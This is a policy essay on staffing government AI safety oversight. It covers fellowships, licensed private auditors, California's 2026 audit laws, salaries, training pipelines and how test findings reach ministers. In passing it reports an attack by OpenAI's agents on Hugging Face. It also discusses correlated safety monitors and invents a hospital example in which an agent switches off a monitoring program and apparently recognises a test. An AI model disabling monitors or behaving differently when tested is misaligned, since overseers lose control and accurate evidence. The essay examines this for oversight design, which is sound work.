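The US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management launched in December 2025, brings people into government for longer periods and different work. According to ClearanceJobs' *200k Salaries and National Impact* (2026), agencies will employ and pay up to 1,000 fellows for one or two years each. Most will be early-career technologists, and experienced managers from private companies will lead and mentor them. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired only about 250 people in a year.

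OPM assesses the applicants centrally, gives every agency the same list to hire from, and hopes to repeat this each year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The first 29 corporate partners include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. Fellows will hear talks by technology executives and take training courses. OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* also promises them a recruiting fair at the end of their term, where they can show their skills to the partner companies.

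According to OPM, its director, Kupor, said that the government relied heavily on contractors and had too little home-grown talent in AI and modern software. He wanted technical talent to stay in government for the long term, but he also expected many fellows to leave for private careers after two years. Their programme ends with a recruiting fair, which makes it harder to keep them in government.

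The Tech Force was not designed for AI safety, but a safety programme could copy its shared list of candidates. A small regulator could then choose from people whose technical skills experts had already assessed. The recruiting fair would be a bad idea for staff who inspect the companies recruiting there.

Supporters of a corps can reply that borrowed experts need permanent staff to work for. If an AI agent began spreading through hospital networks, somebody would have to notice that failures in different hospitals were connected, suspect an agent, secure the logs and decide which skills to call for before any reservist arrived. After the reservists left, somebody would have to check the repair and decide whether the rules should change. Audits and inspections also continue when there is no crisis.

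The surge report largely concedes this point. It calls permanent capacity important and asks for further research on how to employ more officials who could prevent AI risks. Its four reasons make a good case for adding a reserve to a permanent staff, but they do little to justify having no permanent staff.

### Licensed private bodies

Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom and the Mercatus Center, argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a single government regulator is the wrong body to oversee advanced AI. He drew on public choice economics, which treats officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with their own incentives. He argued that companies understand their models better than a regulator does, so officials tend to defer to them, and the rules come to suit the companies.

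Ball also expected lobbying from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose incomes AI may threaten. A central regulator would give them one place to press for delays, or for a rule that a licensed professional must review what a model produces. He thought legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

Ball also had practical objections. Overseeing AI will probably require AI tools, and government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may fail to fund even work that both parties support. He cited the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips with outdated computer systems and too little money. Developers might also refuse to share sensitive information with a regulator that could use it against them.

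But he acknowledged that, by most accounts, the British and American institutes had staffed themselves well despite fixed pay scales and slow procedures. This is useful evidence for the institute model because he was arguing against government regulation.

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would create a commission to license several private bodies. Each body would write its own safety standards and audit its member companies once a year. Developers could choose a body or stay out. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when someone else misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball hoped that competition between the bodies would hold down costs and lead them to try new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor compliance.

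Competition could also reward the most lenient body. As a safeguard, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a careless body's licence, which would end legal protection for every company that body had certified. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that was lax with others. Ball admitted that this is a blunt instrument, and the commission might be too afraid to use it. If one body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits.

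Ball's objection to one powerful regulator also applies less to a corps, because a corps need not regulate anything itself. But its members would still know less about the companies' models than the companies do, and training could narrow that gap but not close it.

### The audit laws of 2026

California adopted a milder version of this idea, SB 813, in September 2026. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee named Fathom as the bill's sponsor and technology trade associations among its opponents. It described the new verification bodies as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a company had gone beyond the legal minimum.

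The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for these bodies. The bodies may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the framework voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers do not have to hire a verification body, and those that do will not get the legal shield Ball proposed. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers may therefore see little reason to pay for one.

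A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029 it will bar anyone not on a state register from selling or conducting certain AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended that ban for a year after the audit.

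Auditors must provide information about themselves to register, but they must demonstrate expertise to be designated under SB 813. Registration will therefore be weaker evidence of an auditor's skill than designation. In 2026, Illinois also passed SB 315, which relies on outside auditors.

### How an official could reject a bad audit

Private auditing reduces the number of testers a government needs, but the government still needs people who can recognise a bad test. It has to be an informed buyer, able to commission outside technical work and judge its quality. California's Government Operations Agency will soon need this ability, because applicants must tell it which benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. If it has no experts of its own, it may end up relying on those engineers to tell it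 which audits of their employers are good enough.

Suppose an auditor reports that a model's safeguards against helping to make biological weapons are "effective" after trying 300 times to get past them and failing every time. An official who knows some statistics would ask what 300 failures can rule out. If one attempt in 100 normally succeeds, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore gives reasonable confidence that the success rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is much lower. If people make 10,000 serious attempts in a year, a rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost 100 successes.

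The official would then read some of the attempts. If the auditor used ten tricks and reworded each one thirty times, and the wording made no difference, the auditor in effect ran only ten tests. If all ten tricks failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the same level of confidence. Recognising the repetition takes some experience of how people get around safeguards, as well as knowledge of statistics.

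The grading needs checking too. Auditors often use another AI model to judge which answers are dangerous, because reading thousands of them by hand takes too long. If the grader misses half the dangerous answers, 300 independent attempts with no recorded success are consistent with a true success rate of up to 2 per cent, rather than 1. The official should ask for a sample of the answers and have a biologist grade them without seeing the auditor's marks.

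The official also needs to check which version of the model the auditor tested. Ball observed that developers change their models' weights almost weekly, so a yearly audit may cover a model that nobody uses any more. The company may also have given the auditor a version with stricter safeguards than the public one. The official needs to know enough about how companies release models to ask for version records and a list of later changes.

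An outside auditor may also depend on the company it is investigating for resources. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office noted in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but an official relying on such an investigation should ask whether the investigator could have continued without the company's help, and whether a related model might overlook the same things as the model being investigated.

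Finally, the official has to say what would make the audit acceptable. Ruling out a success rate above 0.1 per cent, for example, takes about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. The official must decide whether that precision is worth the money, and then defend the decision against a company that wants to release its product.

An official can do all this without knowing how to build the evaluation, though it helps to have run a few. A government that relies on outside auditors might therefore need only a few such officials in each office that receives the auditors' reports. The surge report warns that officials who manage contracts for AI expertise may lack the background to assess the work, and says that agencies need enough in-house expertise to oversee contractors on critical tasks.

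This is a strong reply to Ball, but it supports the case for a corps only in the long run. California needs informed buyers by January 2028, and a four-year academy that opened in 2027 would produce its first graduates in 2031, so the state will have to hire its first buyers from elsewhere.

### Teaching ordinary officials

Most government decisions that involve AI fall to generalists, officials recruited for general ability who move between unrelated policy fields. Wallich pointed out that AI already influences decisions in healthcare, welfare and taxation, often before anyone has explicitly approved its role. The person buying software for a benefits office may be the only one in a position to ask what it does when it makes a mistake, and no corps could put a specialist in every such office.

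A course can reach these officials quickly and requires no new institution. Wallich told GovInsider that training he had developed with a colleague at UK AISI had reached over 400 civil servants and was in high demand. Such programmes teach the basics of what the most capable models can do. They may also make specialists more useful, because officials who know nothing about AI do not know when to ask for help.

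The best reply from advocates of a corps is that a short course can teach only so much. A generalist who had taken one might look at the bad audit and ask who paid the auditor and which version of the model the auditor tested. But it takes practice to work out what 300 failed attempts can show, or to notice that they were really only ten. Generalists also change posts, and when one moves from health to fisheries, the health department loses the training.

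Four hundred is a small number in a British civil service of roughly half a million people. The figure also counts attendance and comes from one of the course's creators, so it is evidence of demand but not of better decisions. Still, the training is cheap enough for a government to offer it whatever else it decides. The generalists would still need an expert to consult when an audit looked wrong.

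### Which disagreements are about facts

Better evidence could settle several of these arguments. A government could give the same new evaluation problem to researchers who left industry two years ago and to others who still work there, and see how far the first group has fallen behind. If the gap was small, the case for borrowing would be much weaker. The government could also plant faults in a model and count how many its own testers and private auditors each found. An unannounced exercise would show how many employers actually release their reservists. To find out whether a course helps generalists, someone could compare the questions they ask about an audit before and after the course.

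Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. Ball worries that a regulator would hold back useful technology, while many supporters of state testing worry more about a dangerous model getting through. Two people could agree on how often each mistake happens and still disagree about which is worse. Ball's plan would also prevent someone injured through the misuse of a certified model from winning most claims against its developer. Whether more careful developers would justify that limit depends on what one thinks the victim is owed.

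Some people believe that only public officials should decide whether a dangerous technology is safe enough, even if a private body would make fewer mistakes, while others would leave the decision to whoever would make the fewest.

People can disagree about pay over both facts and priorities. A survey could establish what a good evaluator earns in industry, but a government would still have to decide whether to pay a young evaluator more than the head of the ministry. The surge report's claim that hundreds of specialists would be too expensive combines an estimate of their salaries with a judgement about what the government should give up to pay them.

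## Whether the state could recruit, train and keep enough specialists

American law caps the salaries of most federal office staff at the rate for an assistant secretary, a political appointee a few ranks below the head of a department. Officials who want to employ AI specialists, in a corps or outside one, have to keep salaries within that cap, get special permission to exceed it, or persuade Congress to lift it.

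### What governments and companies pay

In December 2025 the American testing centre offered a research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), an advertisement from the following February, gave a slightly higher range. Both ranges stopped at the pay cap for their year, so the centre could not simply have offered an exceptional candidate more. UK AISI's advertisements in 2025 offered £65,000 to £145,000, and the technical allowance made up more than half of the top figure.

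| Employer | Post | Advertised pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Research scientist, 2025 | $120,579 to $195,200 |
| CAISSI | Technical staff, 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| US Tech Force | Fellow | About $130,000 to $195,000 |
| UK AISI | Technical staff, 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Anthropic | Research engineer, 2025 | Commonly from about $300,000, plus shares |

Sources differ on the Tech Force figures. Jacobs put them at $150,000 to $200,000 in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*. By either account, a company's starting salary for a research engineer was about one and a half times the most the government would normally pay.

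Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was complaining about a competitor, and very few people can have received offers that large. A government that wants to check safety claims does not need the few researchers whom companies compete for this intensely, so $300,000 is a better benchmark than $100 million.

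The Biden and Trump administrations agreed on little else about AI, but both acknowledged that technical specialists can earn more in the private sector. Under President Biden, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) said the government could not match private pay for technical work. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposed raising technical salaries with powers the Office of Personnel Management already has, which would be quicker than waiting for Congress.

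The pay gap is widest for people who build and test models. An AI safety service also needs statisticians, accident investigators and lawyers, and a university statistician, an accident investigator or a lawyer would often find $190,000 attractive. Some leading researchers accept the lower pay. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, is CAISI's head of AI safety, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But the fact that a few dozen people with an unusual sense of mission accepted lower pay is weak evidence that several hundred would.

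CAISSI could not have employed several hundred people anyway, because its whole budget of $10 million would cover about fifty salaries at the 2026 pay cap and leave nothing for computers. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* shows that none of the centre's six teams was hiring at the end of September. A bill before Congress would give the centre $20 million a year. FedScoop reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million.

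### What the hiring drives produced

President Biden began the AI Talent Surge in October 2023 to bring AI specialists into federal agencies. In the first month, applications for AI work to the programmes that place technologists in government rose by an average of 288 per cent. The US Digital Service, a White House team of senior technologists, received 2,325 per cent more applications for AI work but had made only one AI hire by the end of March 2024, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. Agencies hiring for themselves had taken on more than 150 people by then.

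The surge eventually hired about 250 people, but not all of them were AI experts, because the task force also counted "AI-enabling" staff such as programme managers, lawyers and recruiters. Agencies planned to hire about 500 more by late 2025 and said they would still be at least 350 short.

The Tech Force started with even more interest. Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 that over 35,000 Americans had come forward, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios touts 'incredible' interest in Tech Force*. By April, OPM had sent agencies the names of just over 700 candidates who had passed its checks, FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported. By May, agencies had hired about 200 of them, but only about ten had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*.

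About 500 engineers were at work by mid-November, half the target for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported that the White House gave nearly the same figure a week later. OPM missed its goal but still recruited about twice as many people in eleven months as the previous administration had in a year. Recruiting 200 people a year for an AI safety corps therefore looks manageable on numbers alone.

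The shortfall had little to do with a lack of applicants. The Energy Department wanted ten developers but had money for two, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. More than 100 people applied for one post and about 175 for the other. The department's chief information officer complained of slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme that approves cloud software, blamed the legal preference for military veterans, FedScoop reported.

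Security clearance also delays hiring. At the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The best candidates are the most likely to get another offer while they wait. The Institute for Law & AI suggests letting recruits start on an interim clearance when the first checks raise no concern, which can save months.

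A corps could remove one of these obstacles, the gap between passing selection and finding a post. Under the Presidential Management Fellows scheme, which ran until 2025, OPM chose the finalists and left agencies to decide whether to hire them. Over the scheme's last ten years, about half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies paid OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some finalists may have given up during the long wait.

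In the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other agencies, by contrast hired the fellows itself and lent them out. The fellowship's 2024 group had 70 fellows. In July 2026, 71 graduated after working at fifteen agencies, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Celebrates Largest Graduating Class of U.S. Digital Corps Fellows*. Unless late joiners replaced many who left, nearly the whole group stayed for the full term. A corps that employed its own members would copy the more successful of the two designs, though on a larger scale than anyone has tried with technologists in the United States.

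Senior people are harder to get than junior ones. The Tech Force hoped to borrow about 100 experienced managers from its partner companies, which would let them take unpaid leave and keep shares they had earned but not yet received. In May, about 15 were going through the hiring process and none had started. A new corps would need such people from the start to teach and supervise its first recruits.

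### What a large number of applicants says about quality

The Department of Homeland Security drew the most applicants per post. Its AI Corps, a team of technologists within that one department, received over 14,000 applications for 50 posts, many from people at companies such as Meta and Google, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. So the government could attract applicants from these companies, at least for work on its own AI systems, but the department has since reportedly disbanded the team and reassigned those who remained.

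Having 280 applicants per post does little to show how many could do the job. Online applications take little effort, and jobs for new computer science graduates have become scarcer, so some people may have applied widely. A large pool also makes selection harder when few of the candidates are good.

If 14,000 people applied and 1 per cent of them would make good evaluators, there would be 140 good candidates. A test that passed 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the others would pass 126 good candidates and 693 unsuitable ones. An agency that picked at random from those who passed would choose an unsuitable candidate about 85 per cent of the time. A second test of the same accuracy, with errors unrelated to the first's, would leave about 113 good candidates and 35 unsuitable ones. The second round adds most of the value, but a small regulator filling two posts can rarely afford one.

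OPM's central screening for the Tech Force spreads such costs over many agencies. FedScoop reported that Eric Sidle, chief information officer at the housing department, called the candidates impressive and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. The Treasury's chief information officer was even more enthusiastic. But both men work for the administration that created the programme, and they want people to modernise computer systems. A good software engineer may never have designed an experiment or checked a company's report for omissions. Better evidence would be the share of the strongest candidates who accept offers, and how well they test models two years later.

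### Whether higher pay attracts the wrong people

Some defenders of modest public pay worry that a high salary would attract people who care about money and put off those who want to serve. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested this in an experiment with the Mexican government, reported in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013).

The government was recruiting about 350 community development agents for poor municipalities. At each of 106 recruitment sites, the researchers advertised a monthly wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos, chosen at random. Applicants then took intelligence and personality tests and answered questions about their motivation for public service. Because the wage was random, any systematic difference between the two groups of applicants came from the difference in pay.

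The higher wage attracted abler applicants, as measured by intelligence tests and previous earnings. They were no less committed to public service than applicants at the low-wage sites, and they were more likely to accept a job offer. The researchers estimated that, within the range tested, a 10 per cent higher wage would bring in about 20 per cent more people willing to take the post. The programme assigned candidates to municipalities at random, and those assigned to a distant or troubled one were less likely to accept, though higher pay partly offset this.

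The finding about motivation is more useful for AI safety, because it removes a common reason for keeping pay low. The estimate of how many more people higher pay would attract is harder to apply, because both Mexican wages were good by local standards, whereas an AI company can respond to a government's 10 per cent rise with a larger one. The experiment also measured who applied and accepted, but not how well they did the job.

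Still, a raise on the Mexican scale would be affordable for a small service. Raising the pay of 200 specialists by a third, from $180,000 to $240,000, would cost an extra $12 million a year. That is more than CAISI's present budget but a small part of the $100 million that Obernolte had in mind.

### Staying after the obligation ends

A service obligation lets the state keep people for a time without matching what companies pay, but young people would first have to accept it. Under the American academy plan, an 18-year-old would commit to four years of study and five of service, and would not be free to leave until 27.

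Kupor doubts this would appeal. He told a House subcommittee in 2026 that young people think in "small increments" rather than 40-year careers, which is why Tech Force stints last two years, according to FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people's approach to work*. The article also cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte of more than 23,000 people from the two youngest working generations. Stability was among their top three career goals, and 14 per cent put it first. Neither Kupor's impression nor the survey shows how many young people would commit to nine years in return for a free degree.

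Actual applications for paid state training are better evidence. In July 2026 the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early because it had received more than 15,000 (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). An apprenticeship requires a smaller commitment than an academy, but the response suggests that a corps would not struggle to fill 200 places.

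The harder problem is keeping specialists once their service obligation ends. The CyberCorps scholarships should offer the best American evidence on this, since graduates must work for the government for about as many years as it funded their studies. Congress has told the National Science Foundation, which runs the scheme, to evaluate retention as well as recruitment. The figure usually cited is the placement rate, the share of graduates who find a qualifying job. A high placement rate shows that graduates meet their obligation, but it does not measure how many stay once they are free to leave.

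Students who apply for a service scholarship probably want to work in government already, so many would have stayed without an obligation. Even a good retention figure would therefore not show the scholarship's effect unless an evaluator compared recipients with similar recruits who joined the same agencies without one. No public evaluation appears to have made this comparison, so CyberCorps is weak evidence for any particular forecast of how many corps members would stay.

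When the government froze most hiring in 2025, some CyberCorps graduates could not find the public-sector jobs their scholarships required and faced having to repay the money as loans. Few students would join an AI safety corps that carried the same risk, so the state would have to guarantee them a post and cancel the debt if it failed to provide one.

Digital Corps fellows take on no comparable debt, and their fellowship is meant to lead to a permanent federal job. MeriTalk reported that they typically serve about two and a half years, six months longer than the fellowship. The figure may be low partly because the scheme is young, but the offer of a permanent job does not seem to be enough to keep most technologists for long.

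### Why an official would become an expert

A service obligation can keep specialists in their jobs without making them learn. *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), a mathematical model of the civil service by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, examines why officials would bother to become experts. Its answer is the best theoretical argument for giving specialists secure careers.

The model has a legislature and two kinds of official, "zealots", who care what policy the government adopts, and "slackers", who do not. Any official can put effort into studying a policy field, but what they learn is useful only in that job. The legislature cannot pay directly for this effort, but it can give the official discretion, meaning freedom to choose the policy. Only zealots value discretion, and they will study in order to use it well, provided they expect to keep the job long enough to benefit from what they learn.

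A simplified example with invented numbers shows how job security and discretion give officials a reason to become experts. An official values influence over AI policy as much as an extra $40,000 a year in pay, and would make the effort to become an expert only if that influence were worth at least $100,000 to her in total. If she has a 50 per cent chance of losing the post each year, she can expect to hold it for two years, so her influence is worth $80,000 and she does not study. If the chance is 5 per cent, she can expect to hold it for twenty years, so her influence is worth $800,000 and she does study. Without discretion, she would have no reason to study, however secure her job was.

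The legislature has to give up some control to get expertise, because the officials who become experts are those with strong views about policy. In AI safety, these might be people who think the technology is extremely dangerous, or people who think most rules are pointless. Ministers would have to accept some decisions they dislike or lose the expertise.

Gailmard and Patty's argument depends on expertise that has little value elsewhere. Knowing how a particular farm subsidy works fits that description, but companies will pay for the ability to test AI agents. If an official with that skill could earn $100,000 a year more at a developer, influence worth $40,000 to her would not keep her in government. She would still have an incentive to study, and perhaps a stronger one, because the skill is valuable whether she stays or leaves, but she would have less reason to stay.

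Some of what an AI safety official learns is worth less outside government, such as how to use a power to compel evidence, or what a company promised after an earlier failure. Officials who combine that knowledge with technical skill should be easier to keep than officials who only run tests. Posts also need real authority. If nobody had to act on the corps's reports, its members would have job security without discretion, and the model predicts that the ablest would stop learning or leave.

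### A timetable for the first graduates

This example assumes that a government admits 200 students to a four-year degree every autumn, starting in 2027. It also assumes that 85 per cent of each class graduate and start work at once, and that 5 per cent of those still serving leave in each year of the five-year obligation. These figures are not forecasts, and the 2027 start is optimistic because no government has founded such a school.

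A one-year conversion course for people who are already scientists or engineers can be put through the same sums:

| Classes graduated | Year, four-year degree | Year, one-year course | Officials serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2031 | 2028 | 170 |
| 2 | 2032 | 2029 | 332 |
| 3 | 2033 | 2030 | 485 |
| 4 | 2034 | 2031 | 631 |
| 5 | 2035 | 2032 | 769 |

The last figure is 170 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴), or about 769. The degree takes eight years from the arrival of its first students to produce that many officials, three years longer than the course.

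Losses during the five-year obligation matter fairly little. If 10 per cent left each year instead of 5, about 696 officials would still be serving in 2035. How many stay afterwards matters much more. If everyone left after five years, the corps would never grow beyond 769, and nobody in it would have more than five years' experience. If half stayed on, and 10 per cent of that group then left each year, the corps would eventually reach about 1,430. Approaching that size would take decades, but the corps would have enough experienced people to lead investigations and train newcomers.

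The comparison is too favourable to the conversion course, because a scientist of thirty is unlikely to accept five years of service in return for one year of teaching. If the obligation were two years and everyone left at the end of it, the course would never have more than about 332 officials in service at once. To reach 769, it would have to admit more people or persuade more of them to stay, and either would probably require better pay than the academy's graduates would get.

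Even so, the course is the better first step. Its graduates could be working before the academy's first students finished their second year, and they would bring scientific training that the state didn't have to pay for. The Tech Force's 700 vetted candidates suggest that enough technically able people would consider government work, though most would still need to learn measurement and safety. A degree programme makes more sense later, once agencies know how many specialists they can use.

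### Whether the training would go stale

AI changes so fast that a student might graduate as an expert on systems nobody uses any more. The non-profit METR publishes a measure that shows how serious this problem is. METR times skilled people on a set of computing tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

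METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts that of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. METR calls its results above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to measure them well. A student who began a four-year degree when GPT-4 appeared would have seen the length of the tasks models could complete grow more than 270-fold before the final year, leaving the textbooks from the start of the course out of date.

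But METR's method has lasted better than its tasks. Even if longer tasks replace the old ones, evaluators will still need to time skilled people doing them, choose a fair sample of work and estimate the uncertainty. Specialists who learned why METR built the 2026 test suite as it did could help design the next one, while those who learned only to run it would soon need retraining.

Much of what an AI safety official needs to know is of this lasting kind. The statistics used to work out how little can be concluded from 300 failed attacks apply to any model. So does the design of an experiment that gives some novices a model and others only a search engine, then compares how far each group gets with a difficult laboratory task. The security practice of giving a program no more access than its job requires is older than modern AI and will probably still be in use after today's models have been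 replaced.

Knowledge of safety engineering also goes out of date slowly. One of its basic lessons is that two safeguards give much less protection if they fail for the same reason. Suppose a company has two monitors watching an AI agent, and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of dangerous actions will get past both. But if the company built both monitors on the same model, they may miss nearly the same actions, and close to 10 per cent could get through. An engineer who learned this from working on aircraft or chemical plants would know to ask what the monitors have in common.

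Other knowledge does go out of date quickly, including the tricks that get past a given model's safeguards, the software used to run agents, and what each developer's latest system can do. Students should learn these things at the end of their training and expect to replace them. If every official in a corps of 769 spent one month a year catching up, the corps would lose the equivalent of about 64 full-time staff. That is a substantial reduction, and a government that doesn't budget for it will have the out-of-date corps that critics expect.

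The objection also applies to experienced recruits. A researcher who leaves a developer for the government immediately starts falling behind and loses access to the company's unreleased models. Unlike the student, though, the researcher arrives with current knowledge. Recruits who take a short course also arrive with more current knowledge than those who take a long degree.

### Whether AI tools would do the work instead

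The same progress could reduce the number of people a government needs. CAISSI already uses automated attacks and scoring in its evaluations, and better tools could write test cases, read long logs and draft reports. A government that spent eight years building a corps of 769 might then need only 300.

The time saved depends on how much of the work the tools leave to people. If the tools can speed up tenfold the tasks that take 60 per cent of the hours in an evaluation, the evaluation takes 46 per cent of the original time, made up of the untouched 40 per cent and 6 per cent for the rest. Each specialist could then do a little over twice as much. Even infinitely fast tools would only raise that to two and a half times, because people would still have to do the remaining 40 per cent.

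An Energy Department official used the department's own AI tool to speed up writing the job description for a Tech Force post, but then had to wait for a certified specialist, the only person with authority to approve it, FedScoop reported. Safety oversight has many similar steps that need a person. An official has to decide whether a result justifies delaying a product, and to answer for that decision in court or before a parliament. Somebody also has to check that an AI tool has not missed the fault it was meant to find.

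Demand for testing may grow as well. If specialists become twice as productive while the number of systems that need testing triples, the government will need 50% more specialists. Nobody can say with confidence whether productivity or demand will grow faster over the eight years in the timetable.

The kind of specialist needed may change more predictably than the number. Tools are likely to take over routine testing first, the work new graduates would otherwise start with. The remaining work calls for experience that graduates usually gain by doing routine testing, so a corps would have to teach judgement deliberately, for instance by having recruits repeat a sample of the tools' work by hand and look for mistakes. It would also be wise to keep the intake easy to change. A government can halve the places on a one-year course for the following autumn, but a four-year academy with its own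 campus would take years to shrink.

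## How technical findings reach policymakers and what a corps would change

A government could hire and keep excellent specialists and still make bad decisions if their findings reached ministers late or without their uncertainties. A test result normally passes through several officials before it reaches a minister. Each official shortens it and usually knows less about testing than the one before.

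### From the test bench to the minister

Suppose an evaluator at a government testing institute gives an AI agent a maintenance job on a simulated hospital network. In 3 of 60 runs, the agent switches off a monitoring program that is slowing it down. She reports a rate of 5 per cent and adds five caveats. With only 60 runs, the true rate could be between about 1 and 14 per cent. The company supplied an older version of the model than the one it plans to sell. The institute had only nine days to run the tests. The agent's notes suggest that it sometimes recognised the test, so it may behave differently in a real hospital. A colleague who read the logs thinks one of the three cases was an ordinary software fault.

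Her team lead has to fit six projects on two pages, so cuts the range around the 5 per cent figure, along with the colleague's objection, which the team lead believes she and the colleague have settled. The head of the institute depends on companies to provide their models voluntarily, so waits a week for the developer's reply before sending anything on. By then the model may be days from release. Officials in the department responsible for the institute combine the finding with advice on trade and hospital budgets, and change "5 per cent" to "some residual risk". The minister's private office, the small personal staff who decide what the minister reads, then puts it in that night's papers below an item on a hospital strike.

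Nobody in this chain has lied, and some of the filtering is useful. Suppose the institute's evaluators produce 100 alarming results a year, of which 20 are mistakes. A team lead who catches 15 of the mistakes and wrongly stops 4 of the real results passes on 76 real findings and 5 mistakes. False alarms fall from 20 per cent of the results to about 6 per cent. A minister who heard directly from every evaluator would get all the caveats but also waste time on mistakes.

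Still, the losses add up quickly. If each of the four layers between the evaluator and the minister keeps 80 per cent of the caveats it receives, 41 per cent (0.8⁴) reach the minister, compared with 64 per cent if there are two layers. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five of the evaluator's caveats reach the minister is about 1 in 90 with four layers and 1 in 9 with two.

The 80 per cent figure is invented, and real losses are not random. The caveat that the agent may have recognised the test is likely to disappear early because explaining why it matters takes a paragraph, but it may be the most important of the five.

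Some findings never reach policymakers because testers cannot get access to the model. According to reports in September 2026, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. That month, UK AISI reported that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name every model it had, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A minister who receives no warning about a model therefore needs to know whether anyone has tested it.

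### What an expert with an agenda can convey

The hospital example assumes that everyone wants the minister to know the truth. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard mathematical model of advice from an expert with a stake in the decision, drops that assumption.

In the simplest version of the model, the expert knows how dangerous a system is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the minister knows only that every value is equally likely. The expert can send any message without penalty, and the minister cannot check it before deciding how strict to be. If the danger is θ and the minister chooses strictness y, the minister's loss is (y − θ)², so the minister wants strictness to match danger exactly. The expert's loss is (y − θ − b)², so the expert wants the minister to be stricter by b. Both know b.

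Precise, honest reporting cannot last between the expert and the minister. If the minister believed every number, an expert with b = 0.05 who estimated the danger at 0.40 would report 0.45. The minister would learn to subtract 0.05, and the expert would then add more.

An expert can credibly send rough messages such as "low", "medium" and "high", because exaggerating by a whole category would bring a stricter response than even the expert wants. Each message covers a range of values, and the minister responds with the middle of that range. An expert exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, which requires the border value plus b to lie halfway between the minister's two responses. Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest range has length ℓ, then N ranges have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1.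 Since ℓ must be greater than zero, the number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

| Gap b | Largest N that passes | Next N, which fails | Messages | Borders between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | N = 7 gives 0.84 | N = 8 gives 1.12 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
| 0.05 | N = 3 gives 0.60 | N = 4 gives 1.20 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
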